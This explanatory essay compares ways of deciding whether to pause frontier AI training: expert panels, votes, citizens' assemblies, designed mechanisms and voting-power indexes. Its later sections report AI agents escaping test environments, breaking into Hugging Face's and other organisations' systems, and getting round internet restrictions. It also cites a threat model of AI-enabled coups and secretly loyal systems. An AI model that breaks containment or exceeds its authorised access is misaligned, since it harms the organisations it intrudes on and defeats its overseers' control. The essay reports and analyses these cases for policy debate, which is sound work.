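# Who decides consequential AI questions: expert panels, votes, citizens' assemblies and designed mechanisms compared

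## What is being decided, and what is asked of a procedure for deciding it?

A decision procedure is a rule about who may take part in a decision, how their judgments combine, and whom the result binds. Elections, juries and licensing agencies all follow one. Since 2023, people have increasingly disputed whether to slow or stop developing the most capable AI systems, and who should make that choice. It could fall to the companies that build the systems, governments, scientists, the voting public, or some body that does not exist yet.

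### A halt above a computing threshold

A government, or a group of governments, might have to decide on a proposal to halt the training of any AI system that needs more than 10²⁵ computing operations until developers can pass a safety test. It could let the training continue, pause it on those terms, or ban it permanently.

Training is the automated process that sets the internal values on which a model's behaviour depends. Developers measure the processing power it takes, or "compute", in floating-point operations (FLOP), and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the total as a key determinant of what a model can do. Inspectors can also look for compute, since large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) rely on this in the draft treaty they present in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature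 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which limits training to 10²⁴ FLOP. By their estimates, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so both exceed the proposed limit but would have been allowed under a limit of 10²⁵. The treaty restricts training because a finished model is much harder to control. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor even the small clusters of chips able to run it, and *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that never training it would cost far less.

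Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. That set changes every few months, but a law needs a fixed threshold, and drafters have chosen different ones. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan) sets it at 10²⁶ operations. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that another US bill would pause work at 10²⁵ operations or more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight international proposals, four of which would ban training above a set level. The highest of those levels is a thousand times the lowest.

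A pause is a temporary halt with a condition for ending it, while a ban has no such condition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, would pause advanced AI until a new regulator has rules in place and permanently ban superintelligence. Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, but the sponsors' summary also includes AI that only matches human performance across a broad range of domains.

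"Pause" has caused more confusion than "ban". Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarised a 2023 debate among forecasters and activists, all of whom thought AI dangerous. The proposals included a six-month halt (which nobody present would defend), a stop just before dangerous systems arrive, and a halt until a regulator exists. David Manheim, who took part, came away thinking that many opponents had argued against something supporters did not have in mind. Even a strict limit on compute would not stop all progress. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving systems below the limit, and for that reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research.

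The default is what happens if no decision is reached. At first, training continues by default, so a company that can stall the decision does as well as one that wins it. Once a pause is in force, the default may be that the pause continues. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, Stan reports, the pause would last until the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules, so a Congress that refused to fund the department would prolong the pause without voting to do so. Finke proposes a treaty that would instead lapse by default. It would run for five years while a new organisation drew up the conditions for raising the limit, and if the parties still disagreed about those conditions, they would need a new agreement to extend it by two years. The difference is large in practice, because some moratoria that began as temporary, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests, have never ended,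 as Matthew Barnett pointed out in the 2023 debate.

### Why this decision is unusual

Most of the people affected by these decisions have no part in making them. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, quoted in Office of Sen. Sanders' *AI Data Center Moratorium*, objected that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Giving them to one country's officials instead of company executives would answer only part of the objection because, in Finke's view, the risks fall on all of humanity and not only on the states developing the technology.

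Some of the possible errors are also permanent. Scher and colleagues separate disasters that humanity would probably survive, such as economic upheaval or a war, from the creation of AI systems able to disempower people for good. Governments usually correct a bad policy after seeing its results, but they could not correct a disaster of the second kind. A mistaken pause is easier to undo, but it could also do permanent harm, since patients might die waiting for treatments that AI research would have found.

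Experts disagree widely about how likely the worst outcome is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" result, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. In that year's debate, Nora Belrose argued that alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, was going fairly well and that a pause would damage it.

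The stakes are high on both sides, as advocates of a halt acknowledge. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to foreign inspectors and impose costs on industry and financial markets. An OpenAI safety researcher who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). President Trump treats the matter as a race with China in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). A writer at Astral Codex Ten also counted the absence of AI as a danger. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, and the chance of death or social collapse within a century without AI at more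 than 50%. These are one writer's guesses, but anyone who shares them will not regard a long halt as the cautious option.

Finally, even an excellent decision may change very little if the people it is meant to restrain don't accept it and can ignore it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

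### Questions of fact and questions of value

How likely loss of control is if training continues, and how far behind the nearest rival is, are factual questions. They have answers, even if nobody knows them yet, and evidence bears on them. How much risk is acceptable, and for what gain, is a question of value that no experiment will settle.

A little arithmetic shows how the two fit together. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if work continues and *q* the chance if it pauses; let *L* stand for how bad the catastrophe would be and *B* for everything the pause would cost. Someone who simply weighs expected losses will favour the pause when

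(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *B*, or equivalently *p* − *q* > *B*/*L*.

Suppose that two legislators accept the same invented figures, *p* = 10% and *q* = 6%, so that the pause removes four percentage points of risk. One regards the catastrophe as 20 times as bad as the costs of pausing, so she would need a reduction of more than five points to support a pause, and she votes to continue. Her colleague regards it as 100 times as bad, so he needs a reduction of more than one point, and he votes to pause. Further research on AI would not resolve their disagreement, which is about how to weigh, say, people not yet born against patients alive now. But new evidence could change the second legislator's vote. If he learned that a rival would carry on regardless, so that the pause would remove only half a point of risk, he would vote to continue too.

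It is not even certain that *q* is lower than *p*. Chips keep improving during a pause, and several of the 2023 debaters feared that companies would advance in one jump once it ended, with less chance to find and fix faults than gradual progress allows. But a pause also gives safety research more time. Which effect is larger is an open factual question.

Not everyone accepts weighing the risks against the benefits. When Scher and colleagues write that "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable", the 10% is a factual estimate, but "unacceptable" is a value judgment, close to a fixed limit on risk that no benefit could raise. They defend it on grounds of consistency, because the nuclear industry and others take stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. That is a good argument against anyone who approves of those precautions, but it has less force against someone who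 already thinks nuclear regulation is too strict.

Most questions that reach a decision-maker mix the two kinds, though they often look purely technical, as the threshold does. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and they choose a low number because they think setting the limit too high is far worse than setting it too low. Their limit of 10²⁴ therefore rests partly on a judgment about which mistake is worse, which readers can't see from the number alone.

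Somebody also has to decide what counts as passing the safety test. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers tried to make an AI system produce harmful output. After 3,000 hours in total, no tester had succeeded on all ten test cases, although many had succeeded on some. The experimenters then opened the challenge to outsiders, and within five days several people had broken all ten. Whether the system passed depends on how many attackers it must withstand, for how long, and how many failures are tolerable. Some facts would also be missing, because under a halt nobody could train the large systems to test them, and success on smaller ones may not carry over.

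Manheim concluded that the vast majority of differences in the 2023 debate were about predictions, not values. If that held generally, better evidence would eventually produce agreement, and the choice of procedure would matter less. But the debaters were a narrow group who already had much in common, including a habit of thinking about the very long term. Finke, by contrast, thinks a government might reject an expert council's verdict because it gives more weight to mass unemployment than the council does, or because it is more or less cautious overall. As long as companies act on voluntary commitments, they decide for themselves how cautious to be, and Representative Casar objects that this "is not how this works in any other industry".

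### Competence, legitimacy and dispersal of power

A procedure's competence is its tendency to reach decisions that are good by a standard independent of the procedure. The fact that a majority chose an option therefore doesn't by itself show that the majority chose well. For the halt, the standard is easy to name but hard to apply, because if a government pauses and no disaster follows, nobody learns whether one would have happened without the pause. Evidence of competence has to come mostly from a procedure's record on other questions, where people later learned the right answer.

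A decision is legitimate if those who opposed it have reason to accept it, even if it is unpopular. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) ties legitimacy to justification, which requires decisions to rest on reasons accessible to the people they bind. His plainest example is COMPAS, a program that estimates for American judges how likely a defendant is to offend again. Its maker keeps the method secret, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify it, and Rost rates the arrangement's legitimacy as strained. An AI company that lost its licence over a test it could not inspect would have the same complaint, as would a public told that a system had passed such a test.

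Dispersal of power concerns whether any person or group can settle the matter alone. Besides making the final choice, power includes wording the question, supplying the evidence, blocking the result and carrying it out. Rost uses a related idea from political theory, non-domination, which requires that the people affected can in practice challenge, review and override a decision. Even a council with fifty members fails Rost's test if nobody outside it can contest its decisions.

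These demands can conflict. Scher and colleagues would place their treaty under an Executive Council that begins with two members, the United States and China, because an agreement adapts faster when few parties have to approve a change. Suppose researchers discover a method that reaches dangerous capabilities with a tenth of the compute. Two governments could lower the limit within days, while a conference of all the signatories might argue for a year, and someone could train the system in that time. The small council looks better on competence, but it would also set the limit for every laboratory in the world and decide when to lift it. Its two members have the largest AI industries, so they have the most to gain from choosing a date that suits them. A Brazilian or Kenyan government that thought the date wrong could read the council's reasons but would have no vote. Scher and colleagues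 allow for the council to expand, which would reduce both problems, but each new member whose consent is required could also delay an urgent change.

### Advisory and binding procedures

An advisory procedure produces a recommendation that somebody else may reject, while a binding one produces the decision itself, so the same experts can have much more power in a binding procedure. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, an expert board would give the new department independent scientific and technical advice, and the department would decide. Finke considers a stronger arrangement, in which governments could not raise the compute limit without an expert council's approval, but warns that states would see this as a loss of sovereignty and be less willing to join. He recommends instead that the new organisation propose the conditions, which would require the member states' agreement.

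The line between advice and a binding decision is less sharp in practice than on paper. The Wisconsin court allowed judges to read a COMPAS score but not to let it determine the sentence, and it is unclear how well a judge can disregard a number after reading it. Binding decisions also weaken when nobody can enforce them. Finke assumes a treaty whose members cannot physically stop one another's training runs, so the main penalty for breaking it is damage to reputation.

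### Four families of procedure

An expert panel is a group of people with recognised knowledge of the question, who might judge whether a system has passed the safety test. A majority vote counts every eligible voter, or every legislator, equally and adopts the option that more than half support. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery, who hear evidence and deliberate before they recommend or decide. Designed mechanisms come from mechanism design, the part of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested participants still produce a desired collective result. Examples include quadratic voting, in which casting *n* votes on one question uses *n*² credits, and futarchy, a proposal to vote on goals and use betting markets to choose the policies most likely to reach them.

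## How can one tell whether a procedure concentrates power?

Suppose a government holds a referendum on the halt. Thirty million people vote, and a majority supports pausing all training above 10²⁵ operations until developers can pass a safety test. Every vote counts the same, but a handful of officials could both write the question before the vote and decide afterwards whether a developer has passed the test.

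### Five powers in one decision

Control over a decision has five parts: framing the question, supplying the evidence, making the choice, blocking it, and carrying out the result. In the referendum, thirty million people share control of the choice but not of the other four parts.

The minister who drafts the question decides a good deal before anyone votes. Voters who want a limit of 10²⁴, or a permanent ban, can only answer yes or no to 10²⁵, and where there are several options, the order in which people vote on them can change the winner. The minister may also never put the question to a vote. *Decisions and Nondecisions*, by Bachrach and Baratz, calls it a nondecision when existing power and accepted rules keep an issue from coming up for decision. A government that wants AI training to continue could benefit greatly from a nondecision, because training continues by default and there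 is no result for anyone to contest.

Voters also need to know how dangerous the systems are, and much of that information comes from the companies that build them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a checklist for judging democratic procedures. It covers whether information comes from experts, the existing authorities, a broad range of the public, the people most affected, and the powerful parties whose cooperation makes a decision stick. By that standard voters should hear from AI companies, but this becomes a problem when nobody outside the companies can check what they report.

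After the vote, a court could strike the pause down, or an upper house could refuse to pay for inspectors. If the pause survives, an agency has to measure how much compute each developer uses, write the safety test and mark the results. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, observe that even when everyone has agreed on a threshold in advance, it may be unclear whether a finished system meets it, and that settling this may need a separate collective decision. If the agency alone marks the test, a few examiners will decide whether the temporary pause that the majority voted for lasts six months or twenty years.

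A small body can concentrate power less than a much larger one. Suppose five experts decide whether to halt training, but the legislature words their question, companies and their critics both present evidence in public, a court can set the decision aside, and a separate inspectorate enforces it. The experts have a great deal of power over the choice, but to abuse it they would need several other institutions to help them, or at least fail to notice. One therefore has to ask who holds each of the other powers, and whether the same people hold several of them, as well as how many people make the choice.

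### Measuring the power to choose

Choosing is the easiest of the five powers to measure because it is often done by voting. A participant's voting power is how often their vote changes the result, which can differ greatly from their share of the votes. The usual measure is the Banzhaf index, named after John Banzhaf, who began publishing on it in 1965. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, credit the idea to L. S. Penrose, who published it in 1946 and whom later writers overlooked for decades.

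Take a parliament of 100 seats in which three disciplined parties vote on the halt. Party A has 50 seats, Party B has 49 and Party C has 1. To calculate the index, one lists every combination of parties large enough to pass a proposal and marks each party whose withdrawal would defeat it. A party's index is its number of marks divided by the total number of marks:

β = (the party's marks) ÷ (all parties' marks).

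| Parties voting yes | Votes | Marks if 51 votes are needed | Marks if 67 votes are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A, B | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | A, C | none (the proposal fails) |
| A, B and C | 100 | A | A, B |
| Total | | A 3, B 1, C 1 | A 2, B 2, C 0 |

With a quota of 51, A has three of the five marks, or 60% of the voting power, while B and C have 20% each. Party B has 49 seats and Party C has one, but they have equal power because their combined 50 votes fall short of the quota, so each can help pass a measure only by adding its votes to A's.

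Now suppose the parliament raises the quota to 67 to secure broader agreement on so serious a matter. The index becomes 50% for A, 50% for B and 0% for C. A reform meant as a safeguard has made one party irrelevant and given another a veto. This can happen by accident in real institutions. Felsenthal and Machover show that from 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg's vote in the European Community's Council of Ministers could never affect a decision taken by qualified majority.

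Felsenthal and Machover warn that the index is meant for comparing voters under one rule and is unreliable for comparing two rules, because it always adds up to 100%. To compare rules, they use Penrose's measure, the chance that a party's vote is decisive across all the ways the parties could vote. With a quota of 51, A is decisive in six of the eight possible votes, or 75%, and B and C in two each, or 25%. With a quota of 67, A and B are each decisive in 50%. A has therefore lost a third of its power, but its share on the index fell only from 60% to 50%. With three equal voters, the index gives each a third of the power under both majority rule and unanimity, but on Penrose's measure each voter's power is 1/2 under majority rule and 1/4 under unanimity. Nobody gains the power these voters lose, because unanimity makes the group less able to act.

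Both measures assume that each participant votes yes or no at random and independently of the others, so every combination of votes is equally likely. Real parties don't vote this way. If A and B are rivals who never vote together, then with a quota of 51, Party C decides whether each halt that A supports passes, and B decides nothing, although the index gives B and C the same 20%. With a quota of 67, the rivalry prevents any proposal from passing.

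Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the assumption that people vote at random against American and European elections and rejected it. Under random voting, the chance that one vote is decisive would fall with the square root of the number of voters, so an electorate a hundred times larger would leave each voter with a tenth of the power. In the data, the chance was roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, which would leave each voter with about a hundredth. Close results in large electorates are much rarer than random voting would produce. The assumption therefore makes people in large jurisdictions look more powerful than they are, and some reformers had relied on it to argue for reducing those jurisdictions' weight.

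Felsenthal and Machover defend the random assumption as a deliberate way to isolate the power a voter gets from the rule alone. They compare this to equality before the law, which doesn't make people equally successful in court. In their view, diplomatic skill, political weight and the strength of each side's preferences all affect who gets their way, but the people designing a rule can't know these in advance and shouldn't build them in. That seems right for a treaty or constitution that has to outlast the current governments. The index is good at exposing a vote that can never matter or a veto nobody intended. It is poor at predicting who will win a particular vote, and it doesn't measure the influence of whoever framed the question or will mark the safety test.

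A rival measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, gives A 67% and B and C about 17% each when the quota is 51. It models voting as a contest for a fixed prize that the winners divide among themselves. Felsenthal and Machover recount the sociologist James Coleman's objection that a voting body usually has no prize to divide and is simply deciding whether to act. A halt on AI training fits Coleman's description, since it affects the winners and losers of the vote alike. The prize model would fit better if the same parliament were handing out a limited number of training permits.

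### Vetoes and the default

Coleman also separated the power to get something done from the power to stop it. Penrose's measure combines the two. In the three-party parliament, A can block every proposal whether the quota is 51 or 67, but the higher quota reduces its power to get proposals passed. With a quota of 51, A could have rescued three in five failed proposals by changing its vote. With a quota of 67, it could have rescued only one in three.

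The political scientist George Tsebelis calls anyone whose agreement is needed to change existing policy a veto player. If veto players decide independently and each is as likely to agree as to refuse, every additional one halves the chance of change, so five would all agree only once in 32 times. Even if each agreed to 80% of proposals, all five would agree to only about a third. But an added veto makes no difference if its holder always agrees with someone who already has one. If the United States already had a veto, giving vetoes to three of its close allies would do much less to spread power than giving one to India.

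Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, applied this kind of analysis to the United Nations Security Council and found that its original structure had "nearly immobilized" it. At first a resolution needed seven of eleven votes, including those of all five permanent members. If an abstention counts as a no, 57 of the 2,048 possible combinations of votes met that condition, or 2.8%. The Council later grew to fifteen members and required nine votes, which lowered the proportion to 2.6% and so slightly reduced the Council's power to act.

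Each added veto disperses the power to act, but it also strengthens whoever is content with the default. Before any pause on AI training exists, a government whose companies lead the field can veto one, and training continues. If a pause passes anyway and can end only when every member agrees, the veto becomes useless to that government, while a country that fears AI, or has no AI industry to lose, can keep the pause going for as long as it likes. Under a treaty that lapses unless its members renew it, as Finke proposes, the advantage would switch back, since one refusal to renew could end the pause. The number of vetoes is the same under all these rules, so one can't tell whom they strengthen without knowing the default.

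### How much power has changed hands?

The powers discussed so far belong to people already inside a procedure, but many AI decisions are made by one company or agency without one. Ovadya and colleagues devised their Democracy Levels to track how much of its power such a "unilateral authority" hands over to a democratic process. They call a process democratic if it treats participants as equals at some essential stage. They took the idea of levels from self-driving cars, where engineers use them to describe how control passes in steps from the driver to the machine. The right-hand column applies their six levels to the question of when to end a pause.

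| Level | What the democratic process does | Example: ending a pause |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | A regulator decides alone |
| L1 | Informs the authority, which interprets the result as it wishes | The regulator asks a citizens' assembly for its views |
| L2 | Produces a complete decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a process or criteria fixed beforehand | The assembly writes the conditions, and the regulator may reject them on listed grounds |
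| L3 | Makes a binding decision, if it is feasible and within the assembly's remit | The regulator must apply the assembly's conditions |
| L4 | Begins automatically when a stated event occurs | An assembly meets whenever a developer claims to have passed the safety test |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place | Democratic bodies can change the trigger and the rules |

At L3 the regulator can't overrule the assembly's answer, but it can still decline to ask the question, and that alone may be enough to prolong the pause. At L4 it loses this power. Even at L5 the regulator may still have to carry out the result, so Ovadya and colleagues ask separately whether an authority can bind itself, legally and technically, to do what the process decides.

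Most current practice is near the bottom of the scale. In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic had a roughly representative group of Americans propose and rate principles for an AI system, then edited the results and trained a research model on them. Ovadya and colleagues consider this arguably a move from L0 to L1. A binding promise to adopt the principles could have made the same exercise an L3 process.

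A high level doesn't guarantee that many people share the power. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts, makes binding rulings on individual cases, and Ovadya and colleagues place these at L4. But Meta has given up this power to a small board that was not designed to represent its users. The framework therefore comes with a separate assessment of whether a process is representative, informed and hard to manipulate. Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving to a higher level with a defective process can bind an authority to a bad decision.

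Bachmann and colleagues also object that the framework "remains agnostic about which decisions should be made democratically". Ovadya and colleagues say much the same themselves, but they offer three rough criteria for when an authority should hand over power: the decision harms or benefits outsiders, those outsiders can't reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense of a democratic process. Training a system that might escape human control meets all three, and so does stopping the training if that denies patients a treatment. The criteria therefore support taking the decision away from a company, but they don't settle whether the public should advise (L1) or decide (L5).

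Bachmann and colleagues try to fill the gap by examining each stage of an AI system's development, from deciding whether to build it for a given purpose, through choosing data and training goals, to releasing it. They find decisions at every stage in which the public or other affected groups have a legitimate interest. They also note that developers could keep control of these decisions by citing technical requirements as a reason to disregard public opinion. Their account leaves open who the affected groups are and how much weight each should have. Those questions are a large part of the dispute over a halt on frontier training, which affects nearly everyone.

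### Is it always better to disperse power?

One objection is delay. Ovadya and colleagues say that the need for an emergency response is a reason to choose a lower level, although organisers can sometimes prepare a fast process in advance. The objection is stronger against vetoes than against votes. A referendum among thirty million people takes time to organise, but no single voter can hold up the result, whereas five governments with vetoes may never reach a decision. Ovadya and colleagues also suggest that a democratic process can speed up decisions where powerful groups are deadlocked, because it gives the authority a mandate to act.

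Dispersal can also leave nobody responsible. In Rost's account of COMPAS and similar sentencing programs, states and courts choose their own tools, so no single failure can compromise the whole country, and he rates resilience as adequate. But no national body monitors the tools, the states don't pool data on how well they work, and neither a tool's maker nor the court system has to answer for its errors in any regular forum. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a recall or withdraw a medical device that relies on AI, and it is clearly responsible if it fails to. Rost rates its accountability as strong. These are one analyst's judgments on six cases, and the FDA differs from the courts in many other ways, so they illustrate the objection but don't prove it.

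Concentrated power is open to abuse, and AI may remove one of the oldest limits on it. Anyone who wanted to seize a state has needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the attempt could fail if enough of them refused. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could replace these people, so that a very small group, or even one person, might take over an established democracy. They also warn that the leaders of an AI project could build systems that are secretly loyal to those leaders. If they are right, such a group would have reason to capture any body that controls who may train the most capable systems, and a pause that exempts a government's own laboratory could be more dangerous than no pause.

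How much weight to give the risk of concentrated power depends on forecasts about AI that nobody can yet test, while the harms of delay and confused responsibility are already known from existing institutions. But people can reform a slow procedure later, and they may be unable to reform anything after a successful seizure of power.

It seems possible to let one body act alone and still have others check it. The FDA makes its own decisions, but expert committees discuss them in public, Congress oversees the agency, and manufacturers must report failures. A regulator for frontier AI could likewise have sole authority to order an immediate halt, while other bodies control its evidence, hear appeals and decide whether the halt continues. This would keep the speed and clear responsibility of a single decision-maker, but the checks work only while the regulator depends on people who can refuse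 to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that advanced AI could end that dependence. A court order would then do little to restrain the regulator, because it could act without anyone's cooperation.

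## Who makes these decisions now?

The companies that build frontier AI decide whether to continue training it, and they run most of the tests that inform the decision. No American regulator has the job of deciding whether training may continue. European law restricts what the companies may sell in Europe, and legislators in Washington and London have introduced bills that would take part of the decision away from them.

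### Who can stop a training run inside a company?

OpenAI describes its internal procedure in its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks. Under the April 2025 version, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff assesses a system and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides and may accept any remaining risk. The board of directors can reverse that decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can hold back a release. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the committee could do this even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The agreement refers to releases, so the decision to stop a training run seems to rest with management or the full board.

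Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and may elect a majority of its directors. The trustees don't approve training runs or releases. Under the second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's framework, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Trustees who disagreed could elect new directors, who could then replace the chief executive, but a training run might well finish first. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trustees' powers without the trustees' consent.

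Directors may also be unable to use a power they formally hold. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. A board that stopped a profitable training run would face the same staff and investors, although the dispute over Altman was not about a particular run.

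### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents broke out of an isolated environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company responded with a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August.

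A second pause followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in training had got round its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to a different discovery, that agents had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters cited a report that the company had shelved the October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

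OpenAI's pauses show that a developer can stop quickly without an order from anyone, even when stopping harms its own interests. But OpenAI also chose what each pause covered, set the condition for ending it and would judge whether it had met that condition. This is L0, a unilateral decision, on Ovadya and colleagues' scale. A pause that a company can end whenever it feels confident is a weaker commitment than one that needs an outsider's agreement to end.

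A company can easily withdraw a safety commitment, as Anthropic did. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, and the people the promise protected had no vote on the change. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it.

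Other companies have made similar promises. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Senator Sanders' office collected several and complained that no company had taken "meaningful steps to back up these words". The complaint goes too far, because it dates from early September, after OpenAI's first pause. It would have been fairer to say that nobody could have forced OpenAI to pause.

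### The case for leaving the decision with developers

Developers know the most about their own systems. They see how a model behaves during training, months before anyone outside can use it, and they know which tests it nearly failed. A regulator deciding about GPT-6.1 Astra would have had to start from OpenAI's own results. Developers can also act within hours. OpenAI had started and finished one pause before sponsors unveiled the Sanders–Casar bill on 23 September, which they justify partly by the Hugging Face attack. Roll Call noted that the bill did not have a number when it was unveiled.

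A third argument is that developers pay for their mistakes. A company that must compensate everyone its systems harm has a financial reason to be careful, and it can weigh the cost of delay against the risk better than an official who pays for neither.

Developers probably still know more about their systems than anyone else, but they don't know everything those systems are doing, and they can choose how much of what they know to share. This weakens the argument from information. OpenAI says it worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, four days after Hugging Face made it public. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic's models also entered the real systems of three organisations from test environments run by outside contractors, and that one of Meta's models hacked another company after someone misconfigured a test.

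Liability works well for harms that a company could pay for, but badly for larger ones. In a hypothetical case, a company worth $1 trillion expects to gain $50 billion by releasing a system with a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, twenty times the gain. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, and the release looks profitable. In the worst case, where AI disempowers everyone, no court would be left to award damages.

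The conflict of interest is a problem even when managers are honest, because their revenue depends on the next model and their rivals are building one too. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would also pause. In February Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office quotes both men in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* to support its own bill, so the selection is partisan. But both men made slowing down conditional on others doing the same, which means that a laboratory may continue because its competitors do, even if its managers think the pace is unsafe. Outsiders therefore can't treat a decision to continue as a sign that the experts inside consider it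 safe.

This suggests using the developers' knowledge and speed without giving them the final decision, though it doesn't show that officials would decide better. For instance, a company could be allowed to stop a run on its own authority but need someone else's consent to restart it.

### Amodei's proposal and the employees

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate on it worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first of these whatever others did. Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the essay, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

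Embedded evaluators would mainly change who supplies the evidence. With access to a company's offices and systems, they could notice a failed test that the company would rather not publish, and could say whether a reported pause had really happened. But management could ignore their warnings unless the terms also let evaluators block a run. Much also depends on who picks and pays them, and whether they may speak publicly without permission. Coordination between companies is harder to arrange because rivals who agree to slow production may break competition law, so they would probably need a government's approval.

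Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that a slower path to superintelligence is inadequate because it leads to the same danger, and that governments have to prohibit superintelligence. This argument holds only if safety researchers could not use the extra time to learn how to control such systems.

Employees have no formal vote in these decisions, but in 2023 staff used their influence to defeat a board and bring back a chief executive. In September 2026 some employees took a public stand in the letter "Pacing the Frontier" and in statements supporting the Sanders–Casar bill. One supporter, Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said publicly that the "most likely outcome" of the present course was an existential catastrophe, the Los Angeles Times reports. He stressed that he was not speaking for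 his employer. Employees who speak out deserve a hearing because they have inside knowledge and a salary to lose, but they are not necessarily typical of their colleagues. Staff might equally use their influence to oppose a pause that threatened their shares.

### Washington and Brussels

President Trump said of AI at the United Nations General Assembly in September, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Vice President J.D. Vance has been less optimistic. Miotti quotes him telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop," though this still left the decision to the companies.

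The administration has so far asked for cooperation without requiring it. Trump signed an executive order in June that created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September, he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". Each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for the matter. The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding.

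An external auditor could help, because a director who has received a damning audit will find it harder to claim ignorance later. But the accord leaves the choice with the people who already make it. Trump has also announced an "AI Force" and appointed an official to lead it, but neither step lets the government license or forbid training, which would require a law.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has stronger powers. Under the AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model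 itself, require changes, and restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review them. A panel of independent scientists may alert the Commission to a danger, but the Commission decides how to respond.

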